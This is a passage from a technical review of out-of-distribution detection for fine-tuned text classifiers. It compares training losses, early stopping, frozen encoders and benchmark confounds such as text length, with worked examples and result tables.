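$$\mathcal L_{\text{scl}}=-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p\in P(i)}\log\frac{e^{\hat z_i^\top \hat z_p/\tau}}{\sum_{a\in A(i)}e^{\hat z_i^\top \hat z_a/\tau}}.$$

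The vectors have length one, so each product is a cosine similarity. The loss falls when a text is more similar to its own class than to the rest of the batch. The temperature τ, which Zhou and colleagues set to 0.3, controls how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity.

Suppose a positive review has a cosine of 0.9 with another positive review and 0 with a negative one. The two exponentials are 20.1 and 1, so the loss for this review is −log(20.1/21.1), or about 0.05. Lowering the negative review's cosine to −0.5 would reduce the loss only to 0.01. The loss therefore does little to push the classes further apart, and Zhou and colleagues thought that detection needed more separation.

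Their margin-based loss uses the original vectors, without scaling them to length one. Write *D*<sub>ij</sub> for the squared distance between texts *i* and *j*. Each text has a pull term and a push term, and the loss adds them up over the batch:

$$\text{pull}_i=\frac{\sum_{p\in P(i)}D_{ip}}{|P(i)|},$$

$$\text{push}_i=\frac{\sum_{n\in N(i)}\max(0,\;\xi-D_{in})}{|N(i)|},$$

$$\mathcal L_{\text{margin}}=\frac{\sum_i(\text{pull}_i+\text{push}_i)}{dM}.$$

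Here *d* is the number of dimensions. The pull term draws texts of the same class together. The push term penalises texts of different classes whose squared distance is below the margin ξ. Without OOD data there is no good way to tune ξ, so for each batch the program sets it to the largest squared distance between two texts of the same class.

Suppose the features have a single dimension, with two positive reviews at 0 and 2 and two negative reviews at 3 and 4. The squared distances within the classes are 4 and 1, so the margin ξ is the larger of these, 4. The squared distances between the classes are 9, 16, 1 and 4, and only the pair at 2 and 3 falls short of the margin, by 3. Each review has one partner in its own class, so the pull terms add up to 4 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 10. The reviews at 2 and 3 each have a push term of 3/2, so the push terms add up to 3. The loss is (10 + 3)/4 = 3.25.

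If training moves the review at 2 to 1, both classes have a squared width of 1 and the margin shrinks to 1. Every pair from different classes now clears it. The push terms are zero, the pull terms add up to 4, and the loss falls to 1. From here the loss only pulls each class tighter. It would even be zero if every text had the same vector, so cross-entropy has to keep the classes apart. The full objective is

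$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{ce}}+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{margin}},$$

with λ = 2 for RoBERTa. Despite the aim of greater separation, the margin loss mainly adds compactness, and Zhou and colleagues themselves credit compactness for the improvement.

### Near-perfect results on unrelated datasets

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on SST-2, IMDB, 20 Newsgroups and TREC-10, which groups questions into six classes by the type of answer expected. The OOD texts came from datasets for other tasks. The table gives the FPR95 of Mahalanobis distance in per cent, averaged over the OOD datasets and five training runs.

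| ID data | Cross-entropy only | With supervised contrastive loss | With margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 18.3 | 26.6 | 0.6 |
| IMDB | 0.7 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| TREC-10 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 7.3 | 11.6 | 6.0 |
| **Average** | **7.3** | **10.5** | **1.7** |

The margin loss removes about three quarters of the errors, mostly on SST-2, but the supervised contrastive loss makes detection worse on three of the four datasets. A margin loss built on cosine distance still averaged 3.0%, so the difference does not come from using Euclidean distance instead of cosine similarity.

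Classification accuracy changed by at most 0.3 points. The margin loss also helped smaller encoders, reducing the average FPR95 from 9.3% to 2.0% for RoBERTa-base and from 21.5% to 8.1% for BERT-base. But it helped only slightly with scores computed from the classifier's output. MSP went from 35.0% to 33.7%, and energy from 34.7% to 31.0%.

Uppaal and colleagues later found that the gain also depends on which distance the detector uses. With 20 Newsgroups as ID data and SST-2 as OOD, the contrastive method nearly matched the unchanged encoder with Mahalanobis distance. With nearest-neighbour distance, its FPR95 was 71.3%, compared with 15.5% for cross-entropy. A likely reason is that features in compact classes vary very little in most directions, and only Mahalanobis distance magnifies small deviations in those directions.

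The margin loss had much less effect when the unfamiliar texts came from the same dataset as the training texts. Zhou and colleagues held out one class at a time and averaged five trials. On 20 Newsgroups, the margin loss raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance from 77.2% to 78.5%. On TREC-10, it raised AUROC from 75.5% to 76.6%, but FPR95 got worse, rising from 56.1% to 61.3%. No method in this test reached an AUROC of 80%.

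The near-perfect results therefore concern cross-task shifts, some of which are easy to detect without fine-tuning. The 2021 experiments did not include a pretrained encoder without fine-tuning for comparison. With 20 Newsgroups as the in-distribution data, RoBERTa without fine-tuning accepts almost no texts from other datasets, so the 6.0% in the table is worse than the result without fine-tuning.

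### The margin loss on separate kinds of shift

Chen and colleagues included both losses in the 2023 benchmark that separates background shifts from semantic shifts. The table again gives the FPR95 of Mahalanobis distance, but for RoBERTa-base.

| ID data | Cross-entropy only | With supervised contrastive loss | With margin loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 91.3 | 88.1 | 32.6 |
| IMDB | 47.8 | 63.1 | 4.7 |
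| Tweets | 88.5 | 84.5 | 72.5 |
| Jigsaw | 96.3 | 94.6 | 96.9 |
| **Background shift, average** | **81.0** | **82.6** | **51.7** |
| News Category | 58.2 | 67.0 | 59.3 |
| AG News | 64.1 | 69.3 | 67.5 |
| ROSTD | 1.1 | 3.4 | 11.1 |
| CLINC150 | 12.3 | 12.9 | 12.4 |
| **Semantic shift, average** | **33.9** | **38.1** | **37.6** |

The large improvement on film reviews is surprising. The margin loss uses only class labels, which SST-2 and IMDB share, so it does not reward the encoder for keeping information about length or source. Some of this information may survive ordinary fine-tuning but have little effect on the distance. The same deviation would then count for more once the classes become compact. The poor results with nearest-neighbour distance fit this explanation, although neither group tested it directly.

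The loss did not help with Jigsaw, where the detector still accepted almost every tweet as a Wikipedia comment. It also slightly raised the error rate across the four semantic tests. Most of that increase came from ROSTD, where FPR95 rose tenfold even though AUROC fell only from 99.7% to 97.7%.

The cross-task results were also weaker than in 2021. With SST-2 as ID data, the margin loss reduced average FPR95 from 48.8% to 29.4%, still far above the 0.6% that Zhou and colleagues had reported. With 20 Newsgroups, it raised FPR95 from 15.8% to 18.5%. The amount of training might explain the difference. Zhou and colleagues used a version of SST-2 with 67,349 training examples and made up to ten passes over it, while Chen and colleagues made up to five passes over 6,920 examples. The two studies also shared only some of their OOD datasets. Encoder size is probably not the reason, since RoBERTa-base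 did almost as well as RoBERTa-large in the original tests. An engineer with a few thousand labelled texts should probably expect results closer to the later figures.

### Shorter training

A simpler proposal is to keep the usual loss and stop training earlier. Uppaal and colleagues tested detection after each of ten passes through the ID data, using cross-entropy as the training loss. The table shows accuracy and Mahalanobis distance results, in per cent, after the first and tenth passes.

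| ID data and OOD data | Accuracy | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups, RTE | 79.1 → 85.8 | 96.1 → 94.5 | 22.1 → 28.5 |
| IMDB, SST-2 | 93.8 → 93.9 | 95.1 → 89.3 | 25.4 → 61.8 |
| News Category, held-out topics | 74.5 → 89.0 | 82.9 → 88.7 | 62.6 → 47.9 |

On IMDB, fine-tuning for ten passes instead of one raised accuracy by only a tenth of a point and more than doubled the share of OOD texts that the detector accepted. On 20 Newsgroups, stopping after one pass lowered accuracy by nearly seven points and improved detection modestly, while on News Category it worsened both accuracy and detection.

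However, the News Category result depends on the detection score. With nearest-neighbour distance, AUROC was 92.7% after one pass and 92.4% after ten, up from 81.6% before fine-tuning. In the first pass, the encoder apparently learned most of the features that separate unseen topics, while classification kept improving for much longer.

Unlike the distance-based detectors, MSP improved on IMDB as training went on. Its AUROC rose from 69.9% to 78.1%, though it never caught up with Mahalanobis distance. The advice to stop training early therefore applies to distance-based detectors, but not to all detectors.

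Even one pass of fine-tuning makes detection considerably worse. With IMDB as the ID data, the detector accepted 0.4% of SST-2 snippets as ID when it used the unchanged encoder, and 25.4% after one pass. For RTE, the rate rose from zero to 22.1%, which is most of the total increase. A single pass through IMDB with four texts per batch updates the weights 6,250 times, so checking during the first pass might reveal a better stopping point.

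Uppaal and colleagues also tried fine-tuning after extra masked-word training on the ID texts. Suchin Gururangan and colleagues introduced this method, called task-adaptive pretraining, in 2020 to improve classification. It might help detection by teaching the encoder more about the source of the ID texts before fine-tuning with labels.

When masked-word training was added to fine-tuning, detection was good at first but got worse with more passes. On 20 Newsgroups and RTE, AUROC fell from 95.5% after one pass of fine-tuning to 91.9% after ten, a larger drop than with cross-entropy alone. On IMDB, FPR95 was 16.6% after one pass, the best of the three training methods, but rose to 68.3% by the tenth. Masked-word training on its own does not seem harmful, since Xu and colleagues found in 2021 that it slightly improved an encoder that never saw labels.

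### Training only the head

The most cautious procedure is to freeze the encoder and train only the classification head. This leaves the features unchanged, so the same encoder can be used for both classification and out-of-distribution detection. However, the classifier is less accurate, at about 61% on 20 Newsgroups compared with 86% for full fine-tuning. Uppaal and colleagues got both figures with task-adaptive pretraining, the method that had given them the strongest classifier.

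The result may understate how well frozen encoders work in general, because the head used the first-position vector, which is not trained to summarise a text during RoBERTa's pretraining. On named-entity recognition, BERT did almost as well with token vectors from a frozen encoder as with fine-tuning.

A frozen encoder can even classify better than a fine-tuned one when the test data change. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) trains classifiers to distinguish AI-written from human text, then tests them on text from generators absent from training. A simple classifier on frozen features, with about 25 labelled examples per class, scored 0.893, while full fine-tuning on roughly 30,000 examples scored 0.831. The experiment measures whether a classifier labels text from new sources correctly, not whether a detector can flag those sources, but it shows that how much accuracy is lost by freezing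 depends heavily on the task.

### Keeping the encoder close to its starting point

Some methods limit how far the encoder moves during fine-tuning, which puts them between freezing it and training it freely. Chen and colleagues used three of these methods to test their explanation that fine-tuning harms the detection of background shifts because the encoder loses pretrained features. If that explanation is right, methods that preserve those features should reduce the harm.

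The first is RecAdam, a training algorithm that penalises each weight for moving away from its pretrained value and relaxes the penalty as training proceeds. The second sets the head's learning rate to ten times the encoder's. The third, which Ananya Kumar and colleagues studied in 2022, trains the head alone and then the whole network.

The last two methods address the same problem, which shows up in the gradient of the loss. In a classifier with two classes, let *p* be the probability of the correct class, and let *w*<sub>correct</sub> and *w*<sub>other</sub> be the head's weights for the two classes. The gradient with respect to the text's features is

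$$\frac{\partial \mathcal L_{\text{ce}}}{\partial z}=(1-p)\,(w_{\text{other}}-w_{\text{correct}}).$$

In a two-class task, a new head has random weights and gives each class a probability near 0.5. The first updates therefore push the features in an arbitrary direction, scaled by one minus the probability of the correct class, or about 0.5. If the head already gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, the scale is only 0.1 and the direction is one that separates the classes, so the updates tend to change the encoder less.

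The table gives average FPR95 for Mahalanobis distance.

| Training | Background shift | Semantic shift |
|---|---|---|
| None (pretrained features) | 29.9 | 70.7 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.0 | 33.9 |
| RecAdam | 78.4 | 33.1 |
| Faster-learning head | 76.2 | 31.6 |
| Head first, then the whole network | 60.3 | 41.6 |

The faster-learning head improves both averages a little and has no downside, so it seems worth using. Training the head first has a much larger effect, but it is nearly eight points worse on semantic shift. The resulting features seem to be a compromise between the pretrained and fine-tuned ones, with more information about background and less about the classes than the fine-tuned features have. Training the head first gives an average FPR95 of 50.9% over all eight tests, almost the same as the 50.3% for an encoder with no fine-tuning.

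All three methods reduced the harm, which supports Chen and colleagues' explanation. The results also show that the relevant features are hard to protect indirectly. A penalty on the weights does not guarantee that the features stay similar, because small changes to many weights can add up to a large change in the output.

Fine-tuning can instead constrain the features directly, for example by training the encoder to reproduce a frozen teacher's features. *Knowledge Regularized Negative Feature Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) applies this idea to models that match images with written class names. One loss term encourages high cosine similarity between the tuned and original text features. Constraining the features worked better than constraining the logits or the predicted probabilities. However, the method detects unfamiliar images, so its results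 don't show how much background information a text classifier would keep.

### Learning the distribution of the texts

Zhan, Liu and Wu (2024), in *VI-OOD*, traced the problem to what a classifier models. Cross-entropy maximises *p*(*y*|*x*), the probability of the label given the text, and so has no use for information that does not help predict the label. They proposed maximising the joint probability of text and label:

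$$\log p(x,y)=\log p(y\mid x)+\log p(x).$$

The extra term, log *p*(*x*), rewards the model for capturing what ID texts are like, whether or not this helps with the labels. It has no tractable exact form here, so their method maximises a lower bound. The bound uses a hidden vector *v* that summarises the text:

$$\log p(x,y)\;\ge\;\mathbb E_{q(v\mid x)}\big[\log p(y\mid v)+\log p(x\mid v)\big]-D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(v\mid x)\,\Vert\,p(v)\big).$$

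The encoder turns a text into the mean and variance of a Gaussian distribution, *q*(*v*|*x*), from which the program draws *v*. A classification head predicts the label from *v*, which gives the first term. A small decoder tries to reconstruct the text from *v*, which gives the second. The final term keeps the distribution close to a standard Gaussian. The detector computes its score from *v*.

The decoder reconstructs a weighted sum of the first-position vectors from all the encoder's layers, not the words themselves, and the weights are learned during training. Zhan and colleagues chose this target after looking at a RoBERTa-large model fine-tuned on SST-2. With 20 Newsgroups as OOD data, four scores all worked best in the middle layers, around the ninth to thirteenth of 24, and worse at the last. Reconstructing a mixture of layers should force *v* to keep some of the information that the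 last layer loses, but it can't restore anything that has disappeared from every layer.

RoBERTa-large was trained for 20 epochs on the same four ID datasets as in the 2021 contrastive study, and the OOD texts came from other datasets. The table gives the FPR95 of Mahalanobis distance in per cent.

| ID data | Cross-entropy | Contrastive training | VI-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 11.50 | 2.98 | 3.62 |
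| IMDB | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| TREC-10 | 4.87 | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 7.77 | 5.89 | 0.61 |

VI-OOD averages 1.31%, compared with 6.21% for cross-entropy. The paper gives an average of 3.93% for contrastive training, but the four figures in that column average 2.47%, so either the average or one of the entries is wrong. Either way, VI-OOD's lead over contrastive training comes almost entirely from 20 Newsgroups, and contrastive training is slightly ahead on both sets of film reviews.

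Classification accuracy rose by 0.2 points on SST-2 and fell by 0.6 to 0.8 points on the other three datasets. The detection results are more impressive because they came after 20 passes of training, and long training did a lot of harm under cross-entropy.

Zhan and colleagues also tried the method on the generative model LLaMA-2-7B, using LoRA. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. With SST-2 as ID data, the FPR95 of Mahalanobis distance fell from 84.4% to 12.5%. On TREC-10 it fell from 71.9% to 0.1%, but the FPR95 of MSP rose from 0.6% to 5.7%.

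None of these tests holds out classes from the same dataset or isolates a change of background. A method that models the ID texts should help with background shifts in particular, so testing it on the SST-2 and IMDB pair would be informative.

### Whether tighter classes help

The margin loss pulls each class together, and a study of images suggests that this can backfire. Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, tested CenterLoss, which penalises the squared distance between an example's features and the centre of its class. The pull term of the margin loss does nearly the same thing. For a class with *n* texts in the batch and a batch mean of μ, its contribution is

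$$\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i}\sum_{p\ne i}\lVert z_i-z_p\rVert^2=\frac{2n}{n-1}\sum_i\lVert z_i-\mu\rVert^2.$$

Ray trained an image network on CIFAR-10 and tested it on house numbers, on unrelated classes from CIFAR-100, and on random noise. CenterLoss tripled a measure of how compact the classes were and raised accuracy from 93.1% to 93.4%. But AUROC was lower with CenterLoss on all three OOD sets, averaging 93.7% compared with 94.8% without it.

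Ray suggests two explanations. Tightening the classes may compress the space between them, where some OOD images lie. It may also leave the covariance matrix with a few dominant directions, which makes Mahalanobis distance less reliable. The experiments do not test these hypotheses separately.

The evidence for the harm itself is weak. The version without CenterLoss ran with only one random seed. Over five seeds, the version with CenterLoss had a standard deviation of 0.85 points, and its best run reached 94.5%. Chance could therefore explain much of the 1.2-point difference. The final score also came from a small network trained on real house numbers and noise, two of the three kinds of OOD image in the test. That probably matters less than it seems, because leaving out the house numbers changed the average by only 0.1 points.

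The image network also started from random weights, so it had no pretrained features to lose. For text, the stronger evidence that compact classes can hurt detection is the rise on ROSTD from 1.1% to 11.1% under the margin loss. ROSTD's unfamiliar requests closely resemble the known ones, and some may end up inside or between the tightened classes.

### How much of the gap training has closed

On background shifts, ordinary fine-tuning raised average FPR95 by 51 points over the pretrained features. The margin loss removed 29 points of that increase (about 57%), and training the head first removed about 40%. The margin loss is the better choice because it also loses less detection performance on semantic shift. But almost nine tenths of its improvement on background shifts came from the two film-review tests. It removed little of the increase on tweets and Wikipedia comments, where even the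 pretrained features are far from reliable.

Averaged over both kinds of shift, the margin loss gives better detection than pretrained features or ordinary fine-tuned features, but its FPR95 is about eight points higher than that of GNOME, Chen and colleagues' score that combines those two kinds of features. In their cross-task tests, the margin loss had an average FPR95 of 24.0%, worse than both the unchanged encoder and GNOME. Changing the training is therefore most attractive when a system can run only one encoder and that encoder must also classify accurately. If the system can run two, keeping the original encoder alongside the fine-tuned one gives better detection on average than any of the training methods in that benchmark.

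## Which unfamiliar texts a detector should catch, and whether the tests measure it

Fine-tuned features are better for detecting texts from unseen classes, and pretrained features are better for detecting texts from a different source, so the choice between them depends on which texts a system should reject. It also depends on whether a good benchmark score predicts that the system will reject those texts. It may not, because some of the best scores come from pairs of datasets that a program could tell apart just by counting words.

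### Confidence and likelihood under the two shifts

Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, assumed that the features of a text divide into two independent parts. The semantic features φ<sub>s</sub> depend on the label, as words of praise do in a review. The background features φ<sub>b</sub> do not, such as whether the review mentions a "movie" or a "book". Bayes' rule then gives the probability of a label *y*:

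$$p(y\mid x)\;\propto\;p(\phi_b)\,p(\phi_s\mid y)\,p(y)\;\propto\;p(\phi_s\mid y)\,p(y).$$

The background term is the same for every label, so it cancels, and a change of background would not affect a perfect classifier's confidence. A language model estimates the probability of the whole text, which depends on both parts.

Their experiments compared the two kinds of score on 14 pairs of datasets. Two pairs held out classes, and twelve changed the source within sentiment analysis or natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another). The confidence score was MSP from a fine-tuned RoBERTa. For the likelihood score, they fine-tuned GPT-2 on the ID texts and computed perplexity, which is high when the model finds a text's *T* tokens hard to predict:

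$$\text{PPL}(x)=\exp\Big(-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t})\Big).$$

The paper prints this without the minus sign, which gives the reciprocal. The table shows AUROC in per cent. Its last column gives the score of a simple word-count classifier trained on examples of both ID and OOD texts, which no real detector would have.

| ID data | OOD data | Perplexity | MSP | Word counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
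| News Category, 5 topics | Other topics | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.0 |
| DBpedia, 4 classes | Other classes | 75.4 | 88.8 | 99.6 |
| SST-2 | IMDB | 97.9 | 66.2 | 100.0 |
| SST-2 | Yelp | 98.7 | 57.5 | 99.8 |
| MNLI | RTE | 68.0 | 76.5 | 96.7 |
| **Background shift, average of 12** | | **87.9** | **67.4** | **99.4** |

MSP does better on both semantic shifts, and perplexity does better on eleven of the twelve background shifts. MNLI and RTE are the exception.

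A user could also fool a perplexity-based detector by adding repetition, which is easy for language models to predict and so lowers a text's perplexity. When the OOD texts were MNLI examples with "and true is true" added five times, perplexity had an AUROC of 19.6%, so it usually ranked the altered texts as more familiar than the originals. MSP's AUROC was 51.6%, close to chance.

### How length can inflate a score

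The word-count classifier is almost perfect on every background pair, so these datasets differ in obvious ways. The most obvious is probably length, since IMDB reviews average about 230 tokens and SST-2 snippets about 19.

Arora and colleagues came close to testing a detector based on length when they tried the total log-probability of a text instead of perplexity. Every extra token lowers the total. Suppose a 230-token review averages −3.5 per token and a 19-token snippet averages −5. The review's words are easier to predict, but its total is −805 and the snippet's is −95, so the snippet looks far more familiar. With IMDB as ID data and SST-2 as OOD, this score had an AUROC near zero. Reversing its sign would have made it a nearly perfect detector, even though it mostly measured length.

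Chen and colleagues got an FPR95 of 0.0% on SST-2 and IMDB, which shows that pretrained features differ between the two datasets and that Mahalanobis distance can detect the difference. We can't tell from this result whether the difference is in length, style or subject. It also gives little reason to expect that the same detector would flag a one-line restaurant review.

*Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks* (Baran et al., 2023) provides a rough check on the effect of text length. The benchmark uses RoBERTa fine-tuned on seven News Category topics, with texts averaging 10 words, and two sets of film reviews as OOD data. Its version of SST-2 averages 9.5 words, while IMDB averages 231. Nearest-neighbour distance had an AUROC of 99.8% on IMDB and 96.4% on SST-2, and MSP had 96.6% and 84.2%. Since both sets are film reviews, the scores may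 be lower on SST-2 because length no longer distinguishes the reviews from the news texts, although short texts also give a detector less information.

Text length can also hurt detection. Virtual-logit matching (ViM), which combines the feature vector with the logits, did worse on IMDB (90.6%) than on SST-2 (96.0%), which has shorter texts.

*Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) controlled for length by grouping texts by token count and sampling equal numbers of ID and OOD texts within each group. The features came from Qwen3-0.6B, a small generative model, without fine-tuning. With ordinary text messages as ID data and spam as OOD, controlling for length lowered one score's AUROC from 91.9% to 53.0% and another's from 89.0% to 82.8%, but raised a third's from 52.8% to 80.5%. Controlling for length can therefore change which method looks best. It also changes which texts are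 tested. In one analysis only 30% of the messages remained, so the results describe only lengths that both groups share.

### Easy and difficult unseen classes

Tests on unseen classes vary just as much in difficulty. Baran and colleagues compared eight scores on fine-tuned RoBERTa models. For semantic shift, they trained on one of three branches of 20 Newsgroups (computers, politics or sports) and treated the others as OOD. For background shift, they paired IMDB, SST-2 and Yelp. Each figure is an average AUROC over six tests.

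| Score | Semantic shift | Background shift |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 93.0 | 81.9 |
| Energy | 95.7 | 81.3 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 96.6 | 92.3 |
| ViM | 98.1 | 91.2 |

Semantic shift looks nearly solved here, but the topics, such as hockey and graphics cards, have little in common. On held-out News Category topics, the best of the eight scores reached only 80.1%. The benchmark also shows that fine-tuned features can be useful for detecting background shift. The nearest-neighbour score averaged 92.3%, well above the 72.6% that Chen and colleagues obtained with the same kind of score. However, Chen and colleagues' tests included the difficult pair of tweets and Wikipedia comments, and the two groups trained their models differently. Baran and colleagues did not test an unchanged encoder, so they could not measure how much fine-tuning had harmed detection.

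Another test in the same paper used nonsense headlines, made by drawing words at random from headlines on the same topic. Nearest-neighbour distance separated these from real headlines on the known topics with an AUROC of only 67.6%. The detectors seem to respond mostly to which words appear and much less to whether they form a sentence.

Requests that almost match a supported intent are difficult too. Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021), in *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?*, built tests from such requests. In CLINC150's banking domain, for example, they kept the intent for asking how much a bill is and held out the intent for asking when it is due. They compared the held-out requests with CLINC150's own out-of-scope requests. Of the 100 out-of-scope requests they checked, only four concerned banking and none concerned credit cards.

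The table shows results for RoBERTa, trained on five examples per intent and using MSP as its score. Figures are in per cent.

| Known intents | Unrelated requests caught | Close requests caught | Known requests correct, unrelated test | Known requests correct, close test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking, 10 intents | 97.0 | 78.4 | 83.8 | 83.8 |
| Credit cards, 10 intents | 96.7 | 86.8 | 81.2 | 64.5 |
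| Banking77, 50 intents | 93.9 | 83.1 | 62.1 | 43.0 |

The detector misses more of the close requests on every dataset, and on two it also handles fewer of the known requests correctly. Zhang and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each kind of request, using examples of that kind. A deployed system would need one threshold for both, so its results could be worse.

They also report precision, the share of flagged requests that are unsupported. For banking, it falls from 92.9% on unrelated requests to 78.6% on close ones, mostly because the tests used 1,000 unrelated requests but only 350 close ones. Both tests used the same 500 known requests, and the published figures imply about 75 false alarms in each. If the detector had caught 97% of the close requests too, its precision would still have been only about 82%.

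Shared vocabulary does not fully explain the confusion. The researchers masked the five words that each confusing pair of intents shared most often and tested a model trained on all the labelled data. Even with "pay" and "bill" among the masked words, the model still classified a question about what day to pay a water bill as the bill-amount intent, with a confidence of 0.84. These experiments used only confidence scores, but Podolskiy and colleagues had the same difficulty with Mahalanobis distance.

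CLINC150 also contains labelling errors. "Give me the weather forecast for today" is labelled out of scope, although the dataset has a weather intent. Podolskiy and colleagues pointed this out in 2021, and *Agentic Clustering* (2026) found the same error while sorting the requests with language models. It also found five requests to change the name on a credit card account under the intent for changing a PIN, and three about a lost school report card under the intent for reporting a lost bank card.

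*Agentic Clustering* describes many of the out-of-scope requests as close to a supported intent. This seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues, but they compared the requests with single domains, and a request unrelated to banking may still be close to one of the other 140 or so intents.

Label errors matter most when detectors are nearly perfect. The best fine-tuned RoBERTa accepted 7.3% of CLINC150's out-of-scope requests, or about 73 of 1,000. If ten of those 73 were really supported requests, the corrected rate would be 63 out of 990, or 6.4%. A one-point difference between two detectors could therefore come from label errors.

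### Rejecting a text that the classifier can label

A classifier cannot correctly label a text from an unseen class, but it often still labels a text correctly when only the background has changed. In experiments by Arora and colleagues, a classifier trained on SST-2 was 93.8% accurate on SST-2, 92.0% on IMDB and 94.4% on Yelp. A perfect OOD detector would have rejected every IMDB review, even though the classifier mislabeled only 8% of them.

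OOD detection and abstaining on likely errors therefore call for different decisions:

| Text | OOD detection | Abstaining on likely errors |
|---|---|---|
| ID, classifier right | Accept | Accept |
| ID, classifier wrong | Accept | Reject |
| Background shift, classifier right | Reject | Accept |
| Background shift, classifier wrong | Reject | Reject |
| Unseen class | Reject | Reject |

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, argue that a detector meant to prevent classification errors should be tested on how well it catches them. They recommend measures from selective classification, the study of when a classifier should abstain. Coverage is the share of texts that the system accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among them. Suppose the SST-2 classifier receives 1,000 IMDB reviews and gets 80 wrong. If the system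 rejects 200 reviews, including 50 of the errors, its coverage is 80% and its selective risk is 30/800, or 3.75%. Averaging the risk over all rejection thresholds gives a single score, which also falls when the classifier itself is more accurate.

When Jaeger and colleagues compared methods this way on images, with many kinds of shift, the old MSP baseline did best overall. This makes its poor results on background shift seem less serious. MSP had an AUROC of only 57.5% with SST-2 as ID data and Yelp as OOD, but the classifier was slightly more accurate on Yelp, so lower confidence there would not have been justified.

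There are still good arguments for rejecting these texts. Chen and colleagues note that accuracy tends to drop under background shift and that a wrong answer can be harmful in a safety-critical system. The drop is sometimes large, as when a classifier trained on SNLI, which consists of sentence pairs about image captions, fell from 90.1% accuracy to 77.9% on the broader MNLI. Engineers usually can't measure this drop in advance because the new texts have no labels.

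Abstaining on low confidence does not replace OOD detection either. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) found that existing methods reject images near the boundary between classes but often accept unfamiliar images far from it, because the classifier assigns them high confidence. *TrustLoRA* (2025), also on images, aims to accept only correctly classified inputs from known classes, which means rejecting both misclassified and unfamiliar inputs.

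How much fine-tuning harms detection depends partly on the target. Both targets require rejecting unseen classes, but only OOD detection counts every rejection of a background-shifted text as correct, and fine-tuning makes those texts harder to detect. If the goal is to prevent errors and the classifier handles new sources well, FPR95 overstates the harm.

### The argument that detectors answer the wrong questions

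Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) object more broadly, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, that a distance score measures whether an input's features lie far from the training features, which does not establish whether the input came from a different distribution. Training a model to tell cats from trucks does not require it to learn what separates cats from dogs. They trained an image network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used dogs as OOD data. The dogs' features largely overlapped with the cats', and Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%.

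They trace the errors of distance scores to two causes. The first is that the features sometimes barely differ between ID and OOD inputs. To estimate how often this happens, they trained a linear classifier on labelled examples of both and treated its remaining error as unavoidable. The second is that the distance counts many irrelevant directions, even when the features do differ. Using OOD examples to choose the best directions raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. But the best directions for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others, so nobody could have chosen them in advance.

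One argument for distance scores is that pretrained text encoders have learned from far more than the ID classes. A fine-tuned RoBERTa separates unseen CLINC150 intents from known ones with an AUROC of 98.4%, which would be hard to explain if it had learned only what the known labels required. Li and colleagues accept that broad pretraining generally helps, but they found that a very large image model pretrained without labels still had an unavoidable error above 5% on a difficult dataset.

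However, that error is not a strict limit. A linear classifier can miss a difference that nearest-neighbour distance would detect, for instance when the OOD points lie in the middle of a ring of ID points. The word-count classifier in Arora and colleagues' experiments was also trained on OOD examples, yet MSP beat it on News Category.

Li and colleagues' evidence against feature distances comes entirely from images. Their one test on text used scores from the logits of a BART language model fine-tuned on MNLI. These scores accepted at least 95% of SNLI examples as in-distribution, no better than random scoring. But MNLI and SNLI have the same task, and Arora and colleagues' MNLI classifier lost only 4.4 points of accuracy on SNLI, so high confidence was mostly justified. On QNLI, which pairs questions with sentences from Wikipedia, Li and colleagues' detailed results give acceptance rates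 of 83% to 88%, lower than the 92% in their main text.

Saghir supplies better evidence from text. With ordinary tweets as ID data and hateful ones as OOD, a classifier trained on labelled examples had an AUROC of 64.4%, while the distance from the ID mean had 44.4% on the same features. The average squared distance of a group *G* from the ID mean μ has two parts:

$$\mathbb E_G\big[(z-\mu)^\top P\,(z-\mu)\big]=(\nu_G-\mu)^\top P\,(\nu_G-\mu)+\operatorname{tr}(P\,C_G).$$

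Here ν<sub>G</sub> and *C*<sub>G</sub> are the group's mean and covariance, and *P* is the inverse of the ID covariance, slightly adjusted for stability. The first part measures the distance to the group's centre, and the second measures the group's spread. If the ID texts score 1 + 9 = 10 and the OOD texts score 4 + 3 = 7, the OOD texts have the more distant centre but are closer on average. The hateful tweets followed this pattern. Saghir's features were nine summaries of how the model's vectors change between layers, so the ordinary feature vector might behave differently.

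The objection is right that no distance computed from ID data alone can be reliable for every kind of OOD text. Such distances may still be useful for a particular kind, and Li and colleagues themselves say that what counts as OOD is up to the user. They advise deciding first whether a system should cope with a shift or flag it. The two goals can conflict. For example, training an image classifier to be unsure about outliers lowered its accuracy on shifted images by more than 10 points.

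### What a fair test would control

A fair comparison would test the same encoder before and after fine-tuning, with the same methods for combining token vectors into one vector and the same distance measures. Researchers would also decide in advance whether a high score means a text is unfamiliar, since a detector that ranks texts backwards has failed even if its features are informative.

It would also report a length-only score next to the others and repeat each test on texts of matched length. SST-2 and IMDB texts overlap too little in length for simple matching, but researchers could cut the IMDB reviews into single sentences. If pretrained features still separated these sentences from SST-2 snippets, the case for keeping the original encoder would be much stronger. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026) recommends a similar check for classifiers of fake news and sarcasm, because a random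 split puts the same length cue in both the training and test data.

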